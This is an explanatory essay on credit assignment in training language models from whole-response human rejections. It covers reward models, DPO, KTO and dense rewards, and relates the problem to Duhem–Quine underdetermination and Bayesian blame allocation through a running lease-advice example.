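# Credit assignment when a human rejects a whole model response

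## How a rejected response becomes a training signal

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a performance deserve the praise or blame given to the whole. It arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train them partly on people's judgments, which usually cover an entire response. Someone who rejects a response rarely identifies the word, sentence or missing fact that prompted the rejection, so training has to change the model without that information.

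Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice a lease requires. The response correctly says two months, but it attributes the rule to clause 14.3, which the lease does not contain. It also opens by praising the tenant for asking such a responsible question, and it omits the lease's fee for early termination. The tenant presses the thumbs-down button. Since the notice period is correct, the tenant probably objected to the invented citation, the praise or the missing fee. A combination may also have caused the rejection, since the tenant might have tolerated the praise if the citation had been real. The developer receives only the prompt, the response and one negative mark. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem saw a similar difficulty in failed experiments, which show that a group of assumptions contains an error but not which assumption is false.

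### From a verdict to a number

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. It draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training a model against a response means making its sequence of tokens less likely.

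Most training on human feedback starts from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. OpenAI set out the standard procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements, ranking between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors also recorded particular faults, such as invented facts, failure to follow the instruction and harmful advice. The formula that turned the rankings into a training signal used only which of two responses ranked higher and had no term for these faults.

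Behind that formula stands the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score and that people usually, though not always, prefer the response with the higher one:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two responses, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of response *y* to that prompt. The left side is the probability that a person prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the lease answer has a score of 1 and another answer has a score of 2, a person prefers the other answer with probability 0.73.

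Nobody can observe these scores, so developers train a second model to estimate them. This reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, which outputs one number for the complete response, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. Training minimizes a quantity called the loss. For a pair with chosen response *y*_w and rejected response *y*_l (*w* for winner, *l* for loser), the loss is

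$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the lease answer scores 1 and the rival scores 2, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose the rival and 1.31 when the person chose the lease answer, so surprising verdicts change the reward model more. The loss depends only on the scores of whole responses. When the lease answer loses, a drop in its total score reduces the loss by the same amount whether the reward model now gives lower scores to invented clauses, flattery or statements about notice periods. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the book, Lambert lists the factors this one number combines: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length, taste, the annotator's culture and the design of the interface.

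During reinforcement learning, the language model then writes responses to many prompts, and the reward model gives each finished response a single score. The algorithm makes the tokens of a response more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

Developers can also do without the separate reward model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal of a high score with little drift from the starting model. For any scoring function, mathematicians can write down the model that strikes this balance best, and turning that formula around expresses the score through the model's own probabilities:

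$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. It depends on the prompt alone, however, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels. Putting the remainder into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

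$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)\big], \qquad \text{where } s_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here *s*_w is the score of the chosen response and *s*_l that of the rejected one, both without the cancelled term. π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to response *y* after prompt *x*, and θ is the model's adjustable parameters. π_ref is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the starting point. β, a positive number, sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that reference, and 𝔼 is the average over all preference pairs. The fraction measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. The loss falls when the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, and pairs that the model still ranks wrongly count for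 more. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build such data, still treats DPO as one of three foundational methods. Like the reward-model loss, the DPO loss compares whole responses, and its effect on single tokens depends on further details of the two texts.

### Absolute and comparative rejection

The tenant's thumbs-down is an absolute rejection, meaning that the tenant judged one response without seeing another. In a comparative rejection, a response loses to another one. Developers label the text "rejected" in both cases, but the two events support different conclusions.

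A thumbs-down suggests that a response has a fault but doesn't prove it, while losing a comparison shows only that the person preferred another response. An error-free answer about a lease can lose to one that is equally correct and easier to read. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just the best of those available, and that all the answers in a comparison may be right or all may be wrong.

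The Bradley–Terry model has the same limit. If both scores in the lease example rise by 100, to 101 and 102, the rival still wins with probability 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt. Comparisons between answers to the tenant's question therefore cannot establish whether those answers are good or bad as a group, however many are collected. OpenAI had to set the zero point of its reward model by hand, shifting the scores until the responses its labelers had written themselves averaged zero. A textbook on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes a reward model as a proxy shaped by comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

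Comparing two responses can help locate a fault in a way that a lone thumbs-down cannot. If the lease answer loses to a response that cites the same nonexistent clause, that citation is very unlikely to be the reason, which probably lies in the features that differ between the two responses. The comparison helps less when the responses differ in many ways at once, as two responses from a chatbot typically do.

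Developers can train on absolute verdicts directly. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label on each response. They describe such labels as cheaper and more abundant than preference pairs. KTO measures how much more likely a response has become since training began and compares that change with a reference point, an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. It pushes desirable responses above that point and undesirable ones below it. On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. In one test, the researchers kept only one response per prompt, which removed every pair and 72% of the training data, and the resulting model still did better than its DPO counterpart.

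Such results establish that thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels can improve a model, but they are weaker evidence that the model identifies the fault. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer an intuition for why it might. On their account, a model that makes a desirable response more likely in some blunt way also drifts further overall, which raises the reference point and cancels the gain, so the model has to learn exactly what made the response desirable. But their experiments measured win rates and benchmark scores, not which feature of a response the model had learned. The argument also gives no reason to favour B over C, because a model could stop flattering tenants with no more drift than it takes to stop inventing clauses.

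In practice, one kind of verdict is often converted into the other. To test KTO on existing datasets, its inventors split preference pairs and labelled the less preferred response in each pair undesirable, which they call "a naive assumption". Conversely, Lambert describes datasets whose makers rate each response separately, then pair the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. A response rated four out of five can therefore be labelled "rejected" in training because another response received five. Some companies also train on thumbs-down clicks from consumer products, while others use them only to evaluate their models.

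### One verdict over many decisions

The term credit assignment goes back to Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who used it in 1961. A chess program may make a million internal decisions in a game and then receive only one result, a win or a loss. Minsky considered giving each decision a millionth of the credit. He thought this could work where the decisions are nearly independent, but that systems of that kind can solve only easy problems.

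Minsky's example of failure was a learning program by the researcher Friedberg, which tried to write computer programs of 64 instructions. Whenever one of these ran successfully, the system reinforced its individual instructions. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, so reinforcing them singly makes little sense. In the tenant's case, the fault also lies in a combination, because the words "clause 14.3" are wrong only when the lease has no such clause.

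Standard training gives a language model zero reward after every token except the last, when it gives the reward model's score for the whole text. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides that score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, internal numbers that indicate which tokens the reward model drew on most. This made training faster and more stable. Chan and colleagues also prove that a model that is optimal under the divided reward is optimal under the original one. The method therefore avoids introducing new errors into what counts as optimal, but it can't correct errors already in the reward model. If the reward model has wrongly learned to give low scores to notice periods, its attention weights will direct the penalty to the notice period.

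Credit assignment is harder in the tenant's case than in Minsky's chess example. The rules of chess define a loss completely, so only the contribution of each move is unknown. When a person rejects a response, the standard it failed to meet is also unknown. Credit assignment therefore requires working out which feature of the response caused the rejection, and then which tokens produced that feature.

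A single verdict now covers far more tokens than it once did. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, reports that a typical response in the early work on human feedback ran to about 500 tokens. Models that reason at length before they answer now write 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more on hard competition mathematics. Agents, which carry out a task over many turns with tools such as web browsers, routinely produce 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one software-engineering setup, they averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

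Several widely used algorithms apply the same correction to every token in a multi-turn agent run. Zhang observes that one wrong tool call on the third turn can therefore penalize dozens of correct later steps equally. Most of this recent work uses an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct, but a person who reviews an agent's finished work and rejects it provides no more detail. Song considers a single global judgement good enough for short tasks but inadequate for long ones, where errors and merits are spread unevenly.

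A single thumbs-down on even this short lease answer could teach the model to avoid A, B, C, D or something else, with very different results. If the penalty falls on A, the model becomes vaguer about notice periods, the one thing it got right. If it falls on B, the model might stop inventing clause numbers, or it might stop citing clauses altogether, including real ones. The tenant would lose nothing if the model avoided C. D is an omission, so no token in the response contains it, and the model would have to learn to add what was missing. The model might also learn to avoid something the tenant never noticed, such as the answer's length or subject.

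## What a failed test can show, according to Duhem, Quine and their critics

A developer who sees the tenant's thumbs-down knows that the lease answer failed but has to guess why. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of a 1906 book, Duhem argued that physicists are in this position whenever an experiment contradicts their prediction. Later philosophers extended the argument, attacked it and often confused it with a much stronger one. Only Duhem's weaker argument applies to rejected responses, and even it needs changes.

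### The logic of a failed prediction

Suppose a physicist wants to test a hypothesis, *h*. Taken alone, *h* rarely implies anything about what an instrument will show. The physicist therefore adds a set of background assumptions, *a*, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses. They cover such matters as how the instrument works and which outside influences are too weak to count. From *h* and *a* together the physicist derives an observation, *O*. If *O* fails to occur, the reasoning runs:

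$$(h \land a) \rightarrow O, \qquad \neg O, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg(h \land a)$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". The conclusion is that *h* and *a* are not both true. Either one could be false, or both could be, and there is no logical reason to prefer any of these possibilities. Since *a* is normally a bundle of assumptions, many combinations could be at fault. With *n* assumptions in all, there are 2ⁿ − 1 such combinations, or 31 for five assumptions.

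Duhem took his example from optics. The physicist Neumann proposed that the vibrations in a ray of polarized light run parallel to a particular plane. Wiener worked out that, if so, a certain arrangement of beams should produce light and dark bands. He found no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's proposal is consistent with Wiener's result if brightness depends on average potential energy instead.

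Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and has to guess where the illness is from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and inspect the wheels one by one to find the broken one.

Duhem restricted the claim to physics. A physiologist who cuts a nerve root can watch whether the limb still moves, although Duhem admitted that physiologists also trust physics whenever they read a thermometer. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, finds exceptions within physics too. Kepler's first law puts each planet on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and enough observed positions off any such ellipse would refute it directly. Duhem might have answered that the positions come from telescopes and so depend on optics. Newton's first law, by contrast, describes how bodies move when no outside force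 acts on them, so a defender can always blame an apparent violation on an undetected force.

### Neptune, Vulcan and good sense

Two problems in nineteenth-century astronomy show how hard the choice can be. To calculate an orbit from Newton's laws of motion and gravity, astronomers had to add auxiliary hypotheses, such as that only gravity acts on the planets and that the sun is far heavier than they are. They also assumed that they knew of every planet. The orbit they calculated for Uranus, then the most distant planet known, disagreed with the one they observed. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and dropped that assumption. They worked out where an unseen planet would have to be, and in September 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted position.

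Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory. The point where it comes closest to the sun moved forward slightly faster than the theory allowed. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun, but nobody could find it. In 1898 the astronomer Simon Newcomb put the discrepancy at about 41 seconds of arc per century, less than an eightieth of a degree. For such a tiny discrepancy, a small correction to some auxiliary hypothesis would have seemed the sensible response. But the explanation came in 1915 from Einstein's general relativity, which replaced Newton's whole theory of gravity. It gave a value of about 43 seconds, within Newcomb's margin of error. Gillies observes that the two anomalies looked very much alike, even though the error was in an auxiliary hypothesis in the earlier case and in the main theory in Mercury's.

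Duhem knew that physicists often make such choices well, and he called this ability "good sense". One physicist may protect a theory with repeated corrections while another rejects its foundations. Neither makes a logical mistake, but one of them may still be unreasonable. Duhem's example was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who kept adding assumptions to defend the theory that light consists of particles. That theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. When Léon Foucault measured the opposite, Biot stopped defending it. Duhem wrote that logic did not force Biot to stop, but that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense.

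Duhem conceded that the reasons of good sense are vague, that they do not strike everyone at the same time, and that vanity can delay them. Karl Popper, who made refutation central to his account of science, offered little more guidance. According to *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (2015), he agreed that nobody tests a hypothesis in isolation and advised physicists to guess which hypothesis was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* takes Neptune and Vulcan as evidence that good sense gives very little help in deciding what to blame. That seems right as far as prediction goes, since the same astronomer followed the same strategy both times and was right only about Neptune. Duhem himself judged badly in 1915, when he attacked Einstein's theory of relativity as an offence against common sense.

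### Quine's stronger thesis

In *Two dogmas of empiricism*, the American philosopher Quine (1951) wanted to show that no sharp line separates statements that are true because of their meaning from statements that are true because of the facts. He argued that our statements about the world are tested against experience "only as a corporate body", and he took that body to be the whole of science, including mathematics and logic, rather than physical theory alone. He pictured knowledge as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When experience conflicts with the fabric, people have to adjust something in it, but they have wide latitude in choosing what.

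Quine concluded that people can hold any statement true, whatever happens, if they change enough of the others. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but goes there and sees none, could keep the belief by pleading hallucination or even by revising the laws of logic. Quine thought people give up the belief instead for practical reasons, because they prefer simple theories and want to disturb their existing beliefs as little as possible. On his account, experience alone never settles which statement to give up.

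Gillies divides what philosophers often call "the Duhem–Quine thesis" into two theses, for three reasons. First, Duhem wrote about physics, while Quine's claim extends to every statement. Second, Quine believed the group of hypotheses under test includes all of knowledge, while Duhem had a limited group in mind. Gillies sides with Duhem on this point, because Adams and Le Verrier used many assumptions to calculate the orbit of Uranus, but none about bees collecting nectar. Third, Quine has no theory of good sense, so he lacks Duhem's grounds for calling someone who clings to a refuted theory unreasonable. As a compromise, Gillies proposes that theoretical hypotheses in any science, and even in mathematics and logic, can be tested only in groups, but that these groups are limited in practice and good sense rules out many of the possible ways to rescue a hypothesis.

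The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes two kinds of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits several incompatible conclusions. In holist underdetermination, a failed prediction doesn't settle which of a set of beliefs to give up. In contrastive underdetermination, a body of evidence doesn't settle which of several theories to accept, just as any finite set of points on a graph lies on infinitely many different curves. Duhem raised both difficulties. He wrote that even if Foucault had conclusively refuted the particle theory of light, this would not have established the wave theory, because light might be something else.

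Holist and contrastive underdetermination correspond to separate problems in training. A developer who doesn't know which part of the lease answer led the tenant to reject it faces the holist kind. The contrastive kind arises when several different accounts of what people want all fit a million collected verdicts. That problem could remain even if the developer knew the exact fault in every response.

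### What the critics refute

In 1960 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that logic does not guarantee that *h* can be saved after a failed prediction. Saving it requires new auxiliary hypotheses, *a*′, that together with *h* entail what the observers actually saw. A trivial *a*′, such as "if *h* is true, then we will see whatever we saw", does not count. Whether a nontrivial *a*′ exists has to be settled case by case.

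Ariew (1984) argues in *The Duhem Thesis* that this objection works against Quine but not against Duhem. Quine's claim requires that some adjustment can always save the hypothesis, whereas Duhem claimed only that a failed test doesn't show where the error is, which is true even if every later attempt to save the hypothesis fails. Quine found Grünbaum's criticism persuasive, and in a letter to him called the thesis, as Quine had used it, "probably trivial". Duhem was not always so careful, though. He wrote that physicists could undoubtedly have built a particle theory of light that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared to, but he did not supply one. The case of Neumann is stronger because Poincaré named the replacement assumption.

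Larry Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects to the claim that people can keep any belief whatever the evidence. They may be psychologically able to, but that has no bearing on what the evidence supports. If Quine meant that keeping any belief is always reasonable, Laudan finds no argument for the claim. He separates two ways of reconciling a theory with awkward evidence. The first is to delete the auxiliary hypothesis that led to the wrong prediction, without replacing it. This always removes the conflict, but the theory loses other predictions too. An astronomer could have protected Newton's theory from the evidence about Mercury by giving up all assumptions about which forces act near the sun, but the theory would then have predicted nothing about Mercury and lost every earlier success that depended on those assumptions. The second way is to find a replacement that yields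 the right prediction, and Laudan repeats Grünbaum's point that nobody has shown one always exists.

Laudan is therefore attacking the idea that all responses to a failed test are equally good. He counts Duhem as an ally and opens his essay with Duhem's remark that pure logic is not the only rule for our judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Quine's behalf that the principles of good reasoning Laudan relies on are also part of the fabric of beliefs, and so are open to revision like everything else. This reply has some force as a defence of Quine's general picture of knowledge, but it gives a developer no reason to suspect the correct notice period as much as the invented clause.

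In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) attacks a universal form of contrastive underdetermination, the claim that every theory has a rival that all possible evidence supports equally well. He thinks this claim rests on a crude view of evidence, that an observation equally supports every theory that entails it. On that view, the fossil record would support the theory that the world was created in 4004 BC, fossils included, as strongly as it supports standard geology.

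Norton accepts that hypotheses often need auxiliaries before they yield predictions, but he denies that the result of a test then bears only on the whole group. Astronomers who find the spectral lines of helium in sunlight rely on the optics of the camera, yet the lines are strong evidence for helium in the sun and hardly any evidence about cameras. This part of his argument does affect Duhem, or at least those readers of Duhem who conclude that a failed test supports no judgement about individual hypotheses. A test that cannot prove which assumption is false may still make one of them much more suspect than the others, and philosophers who treat evidence in terms of probability have worked out how much.

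### What a rejection refutes

Duhem's modest claim, that logic alone does not identify the false assumption, survives these objections. Applying it to rejected responses is an analogy that needs its own argument. The nearest work on machine learning uses the philosophy for other purposes. *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains* (2025) applies Quine's web of beliefs to systems that learn causal relationships, and concludes that a failed experiment does not determine which connection in the web to give up. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) cites both Duhem and Quine, but for the contrastive point that infinitely many models fit the same data. *OOM-RL II* (2026) comes closer to the practical difficulty by extending credit assignment to whole deployed systems, where a bad result may come from the model, the data, the training period, the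 execution of a decision or a human override.

The argument for the analogy starts by writing down what would have to be true for a rater, the person who judges the response, to accept it:

1. Every part of the response is acceptable.
2. Nothing that the rater needed is missing.
3. The parts fit together.
4. The rater read and understood the response.
5. The rater applied the standard that the developer intended.

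If these five statements together guarantee acceptance, a rejection proves that at least one of them is false, but not which. As before, there are 31 possible combinations of false statements. The first statement contains a separate claim about each passage, and counting those claims separately gives many more. In practice, the five statements can't guarantee acceptance, because people are inconsistent and sometimes press the wrong button, so a rejection only makes it likely that at least one of them is false.

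The last two statements play the same role as assumptions about instruments. The tenant may have skimmed the answer, thought two months was wrong because a friend's lease requires one, or understood the answer and disliked it. A developer who trains against the answer assumes that none of this happened, much as Wiener assumed the link between kinetic energy and brightness. If the assumption is false, training penalizes a response that had nothing wrong with it.

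When the response is to blame, the fault can take four forms.

| Kind of fault | Example from the lease answer | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Local: one passage is objectionable by itself | The opening praise, to a tenant who dislikes flattery | Cutting the praise |
| Relational: passages are tolerable singly but not together | The praise, to a tenant who would have put up with it next to a real citation | Changing either passage |
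| Missing: the response lacks something | The fee for early termination | Adding a sentence |
| Contextual: the text would suit another situation | "Clause 14.3", which some other lease may well contain | Checking the lease and correcting the citation |

Missing and relational faults make the second and third statements false. Local and contextual faults both make the first one false, but the model should learn different things from them. Learning to open without flattery will help it with any question from this tenant, whereas learning to avoid the words "clause 14.3" will lead to mistakes when someone's lease has a clause 14.3. Duhem's watchmaker, who looks for one broken wheel, would do well only with local faults. When the fee is missing, there is no faulty part to find, and when the fault is relational, both parts are sound and he could replace either.

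### Where the analogy breaks

A developer can ask the tenant what was wrong with the response, which a physicist can't do with a ray of light that fails to produce bands. How well people can state their reasons has to be tested by experiment. The developer can also remove the praise, show the tenant the rest and see whether the verdict changes, which is closer to the watchmaker's method than to the doctor's.

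However, access to the parts does not guarantee a diagnosis. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) describes diagnostic tools for systems in which several AI agents work together. Some of these tools test a suspected cause by rerunning a failed task with edited messages or plans. The paper reports that such tools identify the decisive step in only about a third of failed runs, even with a complete record of what every agent did.

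Comparative rejections fit Duhem's argument poorly. A failed prediction means that something is wrong somewhere, but a person can reject a faultless response because the other one is better, even though all five statements are true. Restoring the deduction would require a sixth statement, that the other response is no better, which is the obvious one to doubt in a comparison.

Faults also come in degrees, whereas Duhem's hypotheses are either true or false. Suppose the tenant rejects an answer when its flaws add up to more than 1 on some scale of annoyance, and that the invented clause, the praise and the missing fee count for 0.4 each. Together they come to 1.2, so the tenant rejects the answer. Any two come to only 0.8, so repairing any one flaw would have prevented the rejection. Since no flaw was enough to cause the rejection by itself, it makes little sense to ask which one was responsible.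 The developer can choose which flaw to repair. Saying that the parts failed to fit together would keep the list of five statements intact, but it would hide this useful fact.

Training differs from scientific revision mainly in how it responds to a failure. Adams and Le Verrier chose one assumption to change, left the others alone and told observers where to look. A training update involves no such choice. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of learning in brains and machines, explains that standard deep learning passes error gradients back through the entire network. A gradient measures how much a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would alter the error. One rejection of the lease answer can therefore change every number that helped produce it, including those that contributed to the correct notice period.

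In this respect an update looks more like Quine's fabric, where a conflict at the edge leads to adjustments throughout, than like anything Duhem described. The penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point roughly corresponds to Quine's preference for disturbing as little as possible. But people revising their beliefs protect the ones they consider central, whereas the penalty depends only on how far the probabilities of responses have moved, so it protects an invented clause as readily as a correct notice period. Any good sense has to come from the developers, who decide which verdicts to train on and whether to ask raters for more than a verdict.

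## Dividing the blame for one rejection by probability

Duhem showed that logic alone can't identify which assumption is false after a failed test, but the rules of probability determine how much more we should suspect each one.

Philosophers called Bayesians express a belief as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The number before some evidence arrives is the prior probability, and the number afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' theorem connects them:

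$$P(H \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(e)}$$

Here *H* is a hypothesis, *e* is the evidence, and the bar means "given". The likelihood, *P*(*e* | *H*), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Evidence therefore favours hypotheses that make it more probable.

### Newton, the moon and the tides

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling applied this theorem to Duhem's problem, using a puzzle from astronomy. The moon's motion was accelerating at a rate that disagreed with astronomers' calculations, which relied on Newtonian theory, *T*, and on an auxiliary hypothesis, *A*, that tidal friction is too weak to affect the moon noticeably.

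Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, sets out Dorling's numbers. His imaginary scientist gives *T* a prior of 0.9 and *A* a prior of 0.6, and treats them as independent, so learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. If both are true, the observed acceleration is impossible. If *A* is true and *T* is false, the observation has a tiny probability, ε, because the scientist knows of no plausible rival to Newton's theory that predicts it. If *A* is false, the observation has a probability of 50ε, whether or not *T* is true.

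| Combination | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* true, *A* true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| *T* true, *A* false | 0.36 | 50ε | 18ε |
| *T* false, *A* true | 0.06 | ε | 0.06ε |
| *T* false, *A* false | 0.04 | 50ε | 2ε |

The last column adds up to 20.06ε. Newton's theory is true in only one of the surviving combinations, so its posterior is 18/20.06, or 0.897. The posterior of *A* is 0.06/20.06, or 0.003. The failed prediction barely lowers the probability of the theory but makes the assumption about the tides very improbable, even though the scientist initially thought that assumption more likely true than false.

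Colin Howson and Peter Urbach used similar figures in a 1989 textbook. They thought the Bayesian model was "essentially correct" because such calculations agreed with the conclusions scientists had actually drawn. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, put the case in terms of consistency, arguing that subjective probabilities (a person's degrees of belief) rationally constrain how scientists should change their minds.

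### Isolating the refutation

Michael Strevens objected in 2001, using an invented example called the Newstein case, that this standard solution combines two effects. An observation can refute the pair *T* and *A*, and it can also bear on either of them in some other way. Dorling's result includes both effects, so it doesn't show how much of the blame comes from the refutation alone. The same thing could happen with the lease answer. Suppose the tenant clicks thumbs-down two seconds after the answer appears. The thumbs-down refutes the joint assumption that the answer was good and that the tenant judged it properly. But the speed of the click is separate evidence that the tenant didn't read the answer, and it would have been even if the tenant had clicked thumbs-up.

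To isolate the refutation, Strevens considered evidence that bears on a hypothesis *h* only by showing that *h* and its auxiliary *a* are not both true. The new probability of *h* is then its probability given that the pair is false. The only way for *h* to survive is for *a* to be false, which has a prior of *P*(*h*)(1 − *P*(*a* | *h*)). Dividing by the probability that the pair is false gives

$$P_{\text{new}}(h) = \frac{P(h)\,\big(1 - P(a \mid h)\big)}{1 - P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}$$

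Let *h* be the claim that the lease answer meets the developer's standard, and let *a* be the claim that the tenant read it and applied that standard. Suppose the two are independent, with priors of 0.9 and 0.5. The probability that both are true is 0.45. The rejection rules out that case, and the remaining cases have a total probability of 0.55. The new probability of *h* is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and that of *a* is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. Most of the blame therefore falls on *a*, which had the lower prior, and the developer should conclude that the answer probably met the standard and that the tenant probably misjudged it.

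A trained contractor's verdict would count for more. If the developer sets the prior of *a* at 0.95, the same rejection lowers the probability of *h* from 0.9 to 0.31.

The arithmetic is simpler using the probability that each claim is false. The refutation divides each of these probabilities by 0.55, the prior probability that at least one claim was false. The chance that the answer is bad rises from 0.1 to 0.18, and the chance that the tenant misjudged it rises from 0.5 to 0.91. Bad judgement is still five times as probable as a bad answer, as it was before the rejection. Duhem was right to the extent that a refutation alone raises the probability that each claim is false by the same factor, so any difference between them comes from the priors.

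With Dorling's priors, Strevens's formula implies that the refutation alone would reduce the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.78 and that of the assumption about the tides from 0.6 to 0.13. Newton's theory kept a higher probability in Dorling's calculation because he also assumed that, if the tides were negligible, no rival theory would lead anyone to expect the observation.

In 2005 Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied that Strevens's simplifying assumption is far stronger than it looks, and the algebra supports them. The formula gives the correct posterior for *h* only if the evidence is equally probable whether *h* is false or *h* is true and *a* is false. For the formula to work for both *h* and *a* when they are independent, the evidence must be equally probable under all three remaining combinations of truth values. In Dorling's example those probabilities differ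 by a factor of 50.

They would probably differ for the tenant too. The calculation above assumed that a tenant who doesn't read the answer is as certain to reject it as a careful tenant who finds it bad. Suppose instead that careless tenants reject one answer in five, whatever its quality. The rejection then reduces *h* to 0.60 instead of 0.82, because a careless tenant is now less likely to reject the answer.

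Strevens replied that Fitelson and Waterman had mischaracterized his assumptions. His formula can still describe the part of the change that comes from the refutation. But a developer needs the final probabilities, which require the full calculation whenever some explanations predict a rejection better than others.

### Four suspects in the lease answer

The method extends to any number of possible faults. Suppose the tenant might object to four things: the notice period, the invented clause, the opening praise and the missing fee. Assume that these objections are independent, that any one of them is enough for a rejection, and that nothing else causes one. If their prior probabilities are 0.05, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the probability of a rejection is

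$$1 - (0.95 \times 0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.90) = 0.521$$

Since each objection guarantees a rejection, its posterior is its prior divided by 0.521. The table also gives results for a tenant who is more likely to dislike flattery and for one who rarely minds it.

| Possible objection | Prior | Posterior | Posterior if the prior for praise is 0.60 | Posterior if the prior for praise is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
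| Notice period | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Invented clause | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Opening praise | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Missing fee | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The posteriors in the third column add up to about 1.25, which is the average number of objections behind a rejection. The sum can exceed one because the tenant may have had several objections at once. Under these assumptions, 77% of rejections come from a single objection and the rest from two or more.

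The last two columns show how much the result depends on the priors. The text and the tenant's verdict stay the same, but the probability that the clause was objectionable ranges from 0.39 to 0.73. Two developers with different opinions about flattery could therefore train on the same click, apply the rules of probability correctly, and try to correct different faults.

Evidence about one objection also changes the probabilities of the others. If the tenant adds that the praise alone was reason enough to reject the answer, the probability of an objection to the clause returns to its prior of 0.30, because the praise already explains the rejection. If the tenant says the praise was fine, that probability rises to 0.75.

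The choice of possible causes to list matters as much as the probabilities assigned to them. If the developer adds a fifth entry, "something else", with a prior of 0.25, the clause's probability falls from 0.58 to 0.47. "Something else" gets 0.39, more than any of the original entries except the clause.

### Where the probabilities come from

Critics of the Bayesian solution accept the arithmetic but question what justifies the priors. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, asks how probable Newton's theory would be if there were seven planets, and thinks that such a number is hard to interpret objectively. He argues that if it only reflects someone's opinion, the calculation gives nobody else a reason to blame one assumption more than another.

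Sober prefers to compare likelihoods and leave priors out. In his example, two companies, one in Madison and one in Middleton, each try out their own tuberculosis test on 1,000 people who have the disease and 1,000 who don't. Madison's test is positive for 997 of the sick people and 2 of the healthy ones, and Middleton's is positive for 990 of the sick and 5 of the healthy. Newman then tests positive, but nobody knows which company made his test.

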